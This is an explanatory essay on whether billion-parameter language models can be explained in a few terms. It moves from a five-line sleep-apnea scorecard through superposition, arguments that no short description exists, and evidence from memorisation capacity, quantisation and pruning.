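# Can billion-parameter neural networks be explained in a few terms?

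## What does the few-terms criterion ask for, and what would it mean for a large network?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its input to its output. A model is a rule that a computer has fitted to data, and it may contain a handful of numbers or many billions. Under the few-terms criterion, which statistics uses for small models, a model is interpretable when it has so few terms that a person can read all of them and follow how they combine. The criterion suits models fitted to tables of patients, borrowers or defendants, where someone may have to defend a decision about a particular person. The neural networks that write text and computer code are far larger, and researchers disagree about whether the criterion can apply to them in any form, or whether part of what they learn has no compact description.

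### A scorecard worked by hand

A scorecard for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, meets the criterion comfortably. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, fitted it to 1,922 patient records in a collaboration with the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital. They had 33 yes-or-no variables to choose from. The doctors allowed at most five, so that colleagues could grasp the model quickly, and they wanted false alarms for no more than 20% of the patients without apnea. The fitted model fits in five lines:

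| Patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | +4 |
| Hypertension | +4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | +2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | +2 |
| Female | −6 |

The model only adds up points and predicts apnea when the total is more than 1. A 63-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 gets 4 points for her age and 4 for hypertension, and loses 6 for being female. Her total is 2, so the model predicts apnea. If the hypertension line were removed from the model, her total would be −2 and the model would predict no apnea.

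The usual way to count terms is the L0 count, the number of entries in a list that are not zero. For a list of coefficients $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_P$ it is

$$\|\lambda\|_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{P} \mathbb{1}[\lambda_j \neq 0]$$

Here 28 of the 33 possible coefficients are zero, so the L0 count is 5. Ustun and Rudin's method minimises the error rate plus $C_0 \|\lambda\|_0$, where $\|\lambda\|_0$ is this count, plus a tiny term that keeps the integer coefficients small. The method drops a variable only if doing so raises the error rate by no more than $C_0$. For the apnea score, the doctors' limit of five was a hard constraint.

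The scorecard lost little accuracy by being short. In cross-validation it caught 61.4% of the patients with apnea and wrongly flagged 20.9% of those without it. A conventional regression with 30 coefficients caught 66.0% at about the same false-alarm rate, so 25 extra terms added less than five percentage points.

A model this short is also easy to check. The hospital collaborators put the scorecard into words as a rule. The rule predicts apnea for a man if he is 60 or over, has hypertension, or has a body mass index of at least 30. It predicts apnea for a woman if her body mass index is at least 40 and she is also 60 or over or hypertensive. The five variables allow only 24 kinds of patient, so all of them can be checked by hand. The rule disagrees with the scorecard on two of the 24. These are the women of 60 or over with hypertension and a body mass index under 40, including the 63-year-old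 above. The scorecard flags them, but the rule predicts no apnea. The rule is therefore not fully faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The scorecard needs no test of faithfulness because it *is* the model, but a summary of any model does, even when the model is only five lines long.

### How few is few?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, stated the criterion most clearly, calling it simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton tied this to the common claim that sparse linear models, such as those from the lasso (a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero), are easier to interpret than dense ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still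 sorts models by simulatability.

Lipton noticed that we can measure what a person has to step through by the size of the whole model or by the work that one prediction takes. These measures differ enormously for a decision tree, which sorts cases with a chain of yes-or-no questions. A tree with twenty levels of questions can have a million end points, but each case passes through only twenty questions.

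Lipton admitted that "reasonable time" is vague, but he argued that human limits confine the vagueness to a few orders of magnitude. So no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with many thousands of terms fails the test, and a compact neural network may do better than a long list of rules. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly points out that each rule may be simple, but with enough of them nobody can work out the decision by thought alone.

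Experiments on people have found a low limit on how many operations they can follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 participants calculate models' outputs by hand, using forms that led them through the arithmetic. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks with three units between input and output. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, and participants reached the point where they could no longer do the task with the largest of these tiny networks.

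*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a subtler test, with 3,800 participants over four experiments. Everyone saw the same New York apartments and the same predicted prices. Only the presentation of the model varied. It had either two variables or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. People who saw a two-variable model with its coefficients were best at anticipating its predictions. In an unplanned analysis, those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw none. So eight terms can be too many for a lay reader in a hurry.

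The same experiments also give a reason for caution about the criterion, because they show that people can read a model and still miss its mistakes. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an odd apartment, one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The gap nearly vanished when a line of text pointed out the oddity, which suggests that the visible numbers had drawn attention away from it.

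### What there is to read in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

Neurons do much of the computation in a layer. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Layers also contain attention, which computes how much each position in the text should draw on each earlier position, then mixes in information from those positions in that proportion. This lets a model connect a pronoun with a name forty words earlier.

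The weights are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

A large network's parameters do not meet the few-terms criterion. A person reading one parameter a second, without sleep, would need about 32 years to read a billion and over 3,000 years to read a hundred billion. Lipton leaves the limit vague by a few orders of magnitude, but five coefficients and a billion differ by more than eight. Counting only the work for one prediction, which helped with the tree, does not help here because a standard network uses nearly all its parameters for every token. Some designs use only a fraction of the parameters for each token, but a fraction of a hundred billion is usually still billions.

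A patient reader who finished the 32 years would still have no idea what the network does, because a weight of 0.017 between one neuron and another doesn't mean anything by itself, as "Hypertension, 4 points" does. Lipton treats the missing property separately, as decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Using fewer inputs may not help either. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat sparsity as a usual part of interpretability for tables but generally not for natural images, where a classifier that used only a few pixels would hardly be easier to understand.

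So the criterion cannot apply unchanged to a large network. If anything in the network can be explained in a few terms, those terms must be something other than single parameters.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The leading candidate for a better term is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person. (In the scorecard literature, "feature" just means an input variable, which causes some confusion.) Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the mechanisms inside trained networks, have no agreed formal definition of a feature. In the working picture, a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point, and a feature is a direction in that space.

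A network is easier to explain when each feature has its own neuron. Some features do, particularly in image networks, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models.

Superposition is the best-known explanation. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a miniature network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it:

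$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

$W$ holds one direction per feature, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network had five features to store and room for two numbers. When all five features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were mostly zero, it began to store extra ones at an angle to each other.

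An idealised case shows why rarity matters. Five directions of length 1 point evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and every constant in $b$ is −0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 0.69. Its two neighbours pick up 0.31 of interference, which the constant cancels, and the two far ones go negative and become zero. The output therefore shows only the active feature, though at less than its full strength. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each pushes the other's reading below zero, and both disappear from the output. The feature between them, which is absent from the input, reads 0.31. Such errors are tolerable only if features are rarely active together.

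Researchers have not settled how far this holds outside miniature networks. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones, Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or only useful, and there is evidence both for and against it. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a network might store only a few features along directions that don't line up with its neurons, or a neuron might track a single concept that the observer has never learned. If superposition is right, it helps with the few-terms criterion by making the terms meaningful, but hurts because there are more terms than neurons.

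Features also have to act on one another. A circuit is a set of units and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. They test such claims by ablation, which means removing a part or fixing its value and seeing what changes. Striking out the hypertension line of the scorecard was an ablation. The L0 count can also be applied to activations, where it gives the number of features that are active on one input. If a network has a million features and fifty are active on a given sentence, the L0 count for that sentence is 50.

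### Three things that might still be short

That last example is ambiguous, and the same ambiguity is behind much of the argument. Someone who calls a network explainable in a few terms may mean that a single answer has a short explanation, such as why the model produced this word in this sentence. They may mean that every part, such as a feature or neuron, has a plain description, however many parts there are. Or they may mean that the whole network has a short description that holds for all inputs, which is what the few-terms criterion originally required. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) makes nearly the same distinctions. It equates simulatability with understanding the whole model and decomposability with understanding it module by module, and it treats the interpretation of individual predictions separately.

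In the apnea scorecard, the descriptions of the whole model, its parts and each answer are all short, so there is no need to specify which one is meant. Other models can be simple in some of these ways but not others. A decision tree with a million end points gives a short explanation of each answer, and each of its questions is plain, but the whole tree is too large to read. A linear model with five terms has a short description, but its parts are meaningless to a reader if its inputs are anonymous, heavily processed quantities. A small linear model fitted to a network's behaviour around a single input briefly explains that answer but tells the reader little about the rest of the network's behaviour. Such local explanations may not apply much beyond that input. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map of the influential regions of an image.

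People who disagree about whether a network can be explained often have different things in mind, whether the whole network, its parts or a single decision. Rudin and colleagues, writing about tabular data, generally want the whole model to be understandable, and prefer a model whose full calculations people can follow to one where they can understand only the predictions. Elhage and colleagues want intelligible parts, because these let people reason about a network without holding all of it in their heads. Sharkey and colleagues describe a good deal of other work in which researchers asked only why a model made one particular decision. So a sceptic who points to the billion parameters and a researcher who replies with a diagram of thirty features behind one sentence may both be right, because the sceptic is talking about the whole network and the researcher about one answer. Even a short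 explanation for every answer would not settle their disagreement, since different inputs can use different parts of the network.

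## Is there a sound argument that no short description exists?

Several researchers have argued that nobody will ever write a short description of a whole network. They argue from general considerations, such as the history of AI or the size of the networks, rather than from examining a particular network. A sound argument of this kind would save people a fruitless search, so the premises are worth checking.

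### Decades without simple rules

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a well-known version of this argument in a 2018 interview, which Hendrycks and Hiscott quote in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). He described a network that correctly decides whether an image contains a pedestrian, and someone who asks why it decided that. Hinton answered that if there were any simple rules for this, it would have been "a solved problem ages ago". The implied argument is that people spent decades looking for simple rules for recognising things in images, and would have found them if they existed. Because they found none, the argument goes, there are none, and the network must be doing something that no simple rules describe.

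*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) collects evidence that people did look for simple descriptions. Chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early vision researchers looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but their successors discarded these methods for networks that learn. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

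Ten years earlier, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) had made a similar point about language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Physics has formulas like f = ma, but an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages, so perhaps theories of language will never be elegant. Halevy and colleagues added that memorisation is a good policy when there is plenty of training data. A model that succeeds by memorising may have no rule behind its answers.

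This record is good evidence against rules that are simple in the terms researchers had at the time, such as edges and phonemes, but weaker evidence against rules that are simple in other terms. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three compact laws. Astronomers had recorded the planets' positions for well over a thousand years by then, so someone in 1600 could have used Hinton's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that no such laws existed. Pedestrians are probably harder to describe with short rules than planetary motion is, but the long failure to find such rules doesn't establish this on its own.

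Sutton's examples also support a narrower claim than the one about minds, since they show which methods perform best as computing gets cheaper. In chess, by Sutton's own account, the winning approach was simpler than the ones it beat, but it needed an enormous amount of computation.

Hinton's argument also addresses the wrong question. The person in his example wants to know why the network made one decision about one image, and that can have a short answer even if no simple rule covers all images. A decision tree with a million end points, for example, still gives a short reason for each case.

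### A terabyte into a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott's own argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, people might be able to make the model far simpler and orders of magnitude more efficient, and might never have needed such a complex system. Developers evidently do need large models, so such a paragraph probably doesn't exist.

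The size of a network's file doesn't determine how long its shortest description is. Almost no one-terabyte file can be described in a kilobyte, a billionth of its size. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are fewer than $2^{8001}$ descriptions of that length or less, while there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different one-terabyte files. But a network is not a file picked at random. Before training, its weights usually come from a pseudo-random generator, which computes them all from one starting number, the seed. A few pages of code and the seed describe that untrained network exactly, even if its weights fill a terabyte.

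The step from a short description to an efficient model is also doubtful, as chess shows. Let $V(p)$ be the value of a position $p$ under perfect play, with 1 for a win by White, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss:

$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \text{the result} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_m V(p_m) & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_m V(p_m) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_m$ is the position after move $m$. This formula and the rules of chess describe perfect play completely, and they fit on a few pages. To use them, a computer would have to follow every line of play to its end. There are around $10^{44}$ legal positions, so a computer that examined a billion billion every second would need more than $10^{18}$ years to examine them all. A large chess network is a practical substitute for this calculation.

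Hendrycks and Hiscott could correctly reply that the formula describes perfect play, while a real network makes mistakes that the formula doesn't predict. But some networks have a short description that includes their mistakes. A Go or chess network that learns only by playing against itself gets no outside examples, so the training code, the rules of the game and the seed determine every weight, as long as the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time. Together, these take up far less space than the weights of a large network. However, the only sure way to predict the network's next move from this description is to repeat the training.

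A better reply would be that neither description explains anything to a person. Lipton's version of the few-terms criterion requires that a person be able to step through the calculation in reasonable time, which makes the size argument much stronger. If a person can work through a set of rules by hand in an hour, a computer can do it in a fraction of a second. If such rules reproduced everything a large model does, they could replace it while using implausibly little computation.

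So the argument works against explanations that are both short and quick to carry out, if nothing so small can do a large model's job. Whether that is true depends on how far people can compress trained networks, which is an empirical question. Even if a compact replacement exists, people may need the large model to find it, just as Kepler needed Brahe's thick catalogue to find the laws that made most of it redundant.

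### Tables with nothing behind them

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts the size argument into mathematics. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(f)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function $f$. According to the "complexity gap theorem", if $f$ is the model and $g$ is an explanation with

$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

for a certain constant $c$, then $g$ and $f$ disagree on at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. If $g$ agreed with $f$ everywhere, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and $f$ would have a program shorter than its shortest program.

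The theorem is correct, but it does not establish how large $K(f)$ is for any actual network, which is what people disagree about. It also does not rule out a short explanation that is wrong on one input in a trillion. Rao acknowledges that no general method exists for computing $K$. Anyone who finds a short description can show it to others, but there is no general way to confirm that none exists.

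Some functions have no short description. If a coin toss decides each output in a table with $2^{20}$ inputs, about a million, the outputs take up 131 kilobytes, and it is overwhelmingly likely that no program much shorter than that reproduces them. This is the opposite of the chess case, because looking up an answer takes almost no computation but the description has to be about as long as the table. Since the entries are random, a network could learn the table only by memorising it.

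Rao also gives a theorem that, for almost all such random tables, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated. For nearly any such table, copying out 60% of it and guessing zero for the rest would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. The counting step in the proof supports the claim only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. That still rules out a summary of a few lines that is mostly right.

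A person can't tell by looking whether a table lacks a short description. If its outputs were the first million or so binary digits of pi, the table would be just as big and look just as random, yet a short program would generate it.

Rao also suggests that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain. For functions that change smoothly, Rao divides the input space into small cubes and records one value for each. With ten divisions per input, three inputs give 1,000 cubes, and 1,000 inputs give $10^{1000}$. But this is the length of a description that works for every smooth function, and particular functions may have much shorter ones. For example, the average of 1,000 numbers is smooth and takes one line to describe. Rao also states a lower bound, but it conflicts with another of Rao's theorems, that a simple function has an equally simple perfect explanation.

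### What the world puts into the weights

Showing that a trained network has no short description requires a reason to think that its contents are more like the coin tosses than the digits of pi. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the most careful argument of the group for thinking so.

Lillicrap and Kording start by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge how good a position is. Long efforts to condense the game into instructional books have had little success, because any small set of rules leaves out a lot that matters. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad human-like abilities to be even harder to compress, because most of the information in them comes from the world, which is full of peculiarities that can't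 be derived from anything else. They give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know things like this about each one.

By contrast, fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand that code. Lillicrap and Kording therefore think that people understand how networks learn far better than what the networks have learned. They also propose a demanding test. Someone with a good compact language for describing trained networks could use it to write a powerful image recogniser directly, without training, which nobody could do in 2019.

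Go is the weaker example because the value of a Go position has a short definition, like the chess formula, and is only hard to compute. The balloon example is more convincing because no rule gives the colour of the balloons in a song. A network that can state the colour must store it, along with countless similar facts, so at least part of a language model must be like the coin-toss table.

But a fact that nobody can compress may still be easy to read. "Children often hold balloons" is as plain as any line of the apnea scorecard. The only problem is that there are so many such facts. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a compact language for trained networks. They also allow that this may be impossible, in which case they would like to see a proof.

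### Expert systems and the rules nobody wrote

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, claims to have something like a proof. It works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a set of readable rules completely describes what a language model does on all inputs.
2. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a program that runs on if-then rules. Expert systems dominated AI in the 1980s, and engineers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew.
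3. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable capabilities are precisely the ones that readable rules can't fully capture.

The argument is flawed because "expert system" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2, the rules could be any readable ones, including rules nobody has thought of. The systems that failed contained only rules that people had managed to write. They may have failed because people couldn't write enough rules or find the right ones, so their failure doesn't show that no adequate set exists.

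In a sense, we already have a complete set of rules for a language model. It runs on a digital computer, which carries out exact instructions on numbers of limited precision, so its program and weights are those rules. Nobody could read and understand them all, but this objection is the size argument again, and the history of expert systems adds little to it.

Cheng expects this reply and argues that no number of discrete rules can capture variables that depend on one another continuously. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. Ding's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the previous cut, and so on. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools that fall short, but formulas often capture this kind of dependence. Newton's law of gravitation takes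 one line and describes how all the planets pull on one another at once.

The failure of expert systems has a more ordinary explanation. The engineers of the 1980s depended on what specialists could tell them, and, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked, "we know more than we can tell". Cheng quotes this remark, and so do Hendrycks and Hiscott, who point out that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking spot over another. Researchers who study a network don't have this problem, because they can read every weight and, as Lillicrap and Kording note, run any experiment they like.

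Even if the contradiction held, it would show only that readable rules don't cover everything a language model does. They might still cover nine tenths of its abilities, including many that no expert system ever had. To justify "precisely the unexplainable ones", Cheng would need to show that readable rules can never achieve more than they did forty years ago.

Cheng also doubts that a model could explain itself, and cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as proof that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself. The theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a full description of itself. For example, programmers write programs that print their own source code as an exercise.

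### Shorter is not always clearer

This would matter even more if understanding something were the same as compressing it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said it is ("comprehension is compression"), and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a similar view in 2018. If they are right, nobody can understand a network that has no shorter description. Lillicrap and Kording come close to this view when they write that, so far at least, they would not call anything a meaningful understanding unless it was compact.

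Queloz and Beckmann accept a close connection but deny that the two are the same. They use a standard way of measuring compression, in which a person describes some data $D$ by first stating a model $M$ and then listing whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where $L$ is length in bits and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of the leftovers. Take another table with $2^{20}$ inputs, in which the output is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, apart from 1,000 exceptions at random places. The rule takes one line. Each exception takes 20 bits to locate, so the list of exceptions takes 2.5 kilobytes, against 131 for the raw table. The rule by itself is right 99.9% of the time.

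A network might similarly have a modest set of general rules and a very long list of exceptions. Its full description would be long, but a reader could still learn a great deal from the rules alone. Whether the reader can safely skip the exceptions depends on what the explanation is for, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think the danger often comes from the exceptions.

Compression can also fail to produce understanding. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. This makes the book much shorter, but the stenographer has only exploited patterns in the notation and still can't predict where Venus will be next week.

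A more compressed description can be harder to follow. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other logical operators from a single one, ↑, which means "not both". This cuts the vocabulary to one symbol, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). People reason better with a few more symbols than they need. Similarly, even if someone found a network's shortest description, a longer one in better-chosen terms might be more useful.

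Queloz and Beckmann also argue that human understanding tends to be compact because people have to show others that they understand something and have to teach it. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to end up with "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. This is a reason to expect networks to be hard to read by default, but it doesn't show that they have to be.

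### From a paragraph to a reference book

There is a strong argument that one paragraph can't describe everything a model does, and it doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Suppose a model can give the birth dates of 10,000 people born in the same century. Each date is one of about 36,500, which takes about 15 bits to specify, and no rule derives it from the person's name. The dates therefore take up about 19 kilobytes, too much for a paragraph of about one kilobyte, and large language models can give far more facts than these. An author could save space by writing that the model can give the dates in some encyclopedia, but the reader would then need the encyclopedia and still wouldn't know which dates the model gets wrong.

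This count doesn't rule out a *long* account that people can read. For example, the English grammar that Halevy and colleagues mention runs to over 1,700 pages and is incomplete, but people wrote it and others can look things up in it. At about 3,000 characters a page, it takes up some 5 megabytes, or about 1/200,000 of a terabyte. It covers only the grammar of one language, so a similar work on a whole language model would have to be much longer. Such a work would fail the few-terms criterion as a whole, though each entry might pass.

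Short explanations of single behaviours are also possible. Rao argues that an explanation limited to one region of the inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model. Cheng draws the most sweeping conclusion but still thinks local explanations are worth having because they reduce the most dangerous blind spots. In the birth-date example, the 19 kilobytes are a list of answers and don't describe how the model finds them. It may use the same short procedure for all 10,000 people, even though the dates follow no pattern.

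## How much of what a network has learned can be compressed?

Some of what a trained network learns, such as a list of 10,000 birth dates, can't be shortened, but the network also learns grammar, arithmetic and much else that may have a shorter form. To find out how much can be compressed, researchers measure description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language.

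### Paying for the model and for its mistakes

The rule for odd and even numbers and its list of exceptions together made up a two-part code. A language model gives probabilities, so the second part of its code charges for surprise:

$$L(D) = L(M) + \sum_i -\log_2 P_M(x_i)$$

Here $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and $P_M(x_i)$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Encoding a token takes one bit if its probability was 1/2 and ten bits if it was 1/1,024.

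Suppose the tokens of a text come from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that each takes 11 bits to encode without a model. A model that takes 5 million bits to describe reduces the average to 3 bits per token. For a text of a million tokens, the total, including the model, falls from 11 million bits to 8 million. For half a million tokens, it rises from 5.5 million to 6.5 million. With more data, a longer model can therefore still reduce the total.

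$L(M)$ is hard to find for an actual network. The file size is an upper limit, but it can be far larger than $L(M)$, as it is for an untrained network generated from a seed.

### How many bits fit into a parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training networks on data that can't be compressed. They drew sequences of 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained exactly 704 bits and no pattern. A network that predicts such a sequence better than chance must have stored some of it. For each sequence, they subtracted from 704 the number of bits needed to encode it using the trained network's predictions, then added up the differences over the dataset.

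The networks were small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As the dataset grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. Across all sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83, so almost none of the extra bits stored data.

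Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured something closer to ordinary knowledge. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained networks on short biographies. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those with 100 exposures stored about 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20.

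The figure depends on the training, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter in a different set-up. All of these figures are lower bounds on what a network could store, since training may not make the best use of the parameters.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits at eight bits per character, so the network has room for about 150,000 pages. At 2 bits per parameter it has room for 83,000, and at 0.78 for over 30,000. Reading 150,000 pages at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take 625 days. For a network with a hundred billion parameters, reading the equivalent number of pages would take about 170 years.

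But this capacity is for patternless data, and networks trained on ordinary text also learn patterns. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web pages. On small datasets, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. On larger ones, they memorised less about particular passages and got better at predicting new text, perhaps because a network at capacity can only improve by reusing the same information for many passages. Capacity therefore limits how much detail a network can memorise, but we can't infer from it how much of what the network has learned can be compressed.

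### Smaller files

Engineers compress networks to run them on cheaper hardware, and their results show how much of a network's file is unnecessary. Quantisation rounds every weight to fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero.

Rounding a network's weights to fewer bits reduces its accuracy little at first. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compares two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Going from 16 bits per weight to 6 caused no measurable loss of accuracy, though the rounded models were more likely to change their answer when the options were reordered. Below 4 bits, accuracy drops clearly. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), a billion-parameter model averaged 61.2% on eight tests at 4 bits, 55.5% at 3 and 41.6% at 2. Networks that already store as much knowledge as they can hold start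 to lose it at higher precision. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks lost none at 8 bits, but at 4 bits they held 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter instead of 2.

Pruning also does little damage at first. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports that LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It rose to 5.86 when one of the better methods removed 30% of the weights, and to 6.21 at 40%. With half the weights removed, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.4% to about 55%.

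The two-part code offers a test of whether the missing 40% of weights mattered. Dropping 2.8 billion 16-bit weights saves about 38 billion bits, after subtracting the bits needed to record which ones are gone. The rise in perplexity adds 0.13 bits per token. If that increase were the same on all text, the pruned model would give the shorter total only up to about 300 billion tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a model of similar size whose developers used 15 trillion tokens of training text. At that scale, keeping the weights that seemed expendable would give the shorter total.

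Heavier pruning destroys abilities. *OBC-Prune* (2026) prunes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to as much as 90% sparsity (the share of weights removed). Its best method kept accuracy at about 46% with 70% of the weights removed, but accuracy collapsed at 80%. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) prunes another model of that size to as much as 99% sparsity, which still leaves 70 million weights. Reading them at one per second would take over two years.

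Average scores can also hide losses of knowledge. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models did much worse at knowledge questions after pruning removed 25 to 30% of their weights, while perplexity barely changed. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025), the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model that had to answer from memory collapsed when between 30% and 40% of its weights were removed. In *UniComp* (2026), a pruned 8-billion-parameter model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning. This seems to contradict the other results, but the knowledge tests were multiple-choice, and a model with a damaged memory might still recognise an answer that it could no longer produce.

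None of this makes a network readable. A quantised network has as many weights as before, and rounding them doesn't make them easier to interpret. A pruned network has fewer connections, but still far too many to follow, and a neuron can still respond to several unrelated things. Compression can even make a file harder to read. A better compressor could use any pattern left in the file to shorten it further, so a perfectly compressed file would look random.

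### Why the space fills up

Part of the space probably goes to rare cases. Feldman (2020) argued in *Does learning require memorization?* that a learner may have to memorise them to be accurate. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that a few types of case are common and a great many are so rare that each appears only once or twice in training. In a collection of bird photographs, for example, thousands of species might appear only once. A learner that ignores single examples as noise will fail on these species when they appear again. It will do better if it remembers them, but it can't tell a rare species from a mislabelled photograph, so it has to remember the mistakes too.

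Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) went further in *When is memorization of irrelevant training data necessary for high-accuracy learning?* They proved that for certain artificial tasks, any sufficiently accurate learner must retain nearly all the information in many of its examples, including details irrelevant to the task. Neither result proves that ordinary language works this way, though language does have a long tail. Language models do memorise some of their training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that larger models repeat more of it word for word, and that models are more likely to repeat a passage if they have seen more copies of it.

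Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the long tail to skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, where "quantization" has nothing to do with rounding weights. In their model, what a network knows comes in separate units, and the network either has a unit or lacks it. The units differ in how often they are useful, and the frequency of the $k$-th most useful one follows a power law:

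$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

A network learns the most useful units first. Once it has learned $n$ of them, its remaining error comes from the others and is roughly a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the error takes four times as many units. On this account, each unit might have a short description, but the list of units grows with every improvement and has no natural end.

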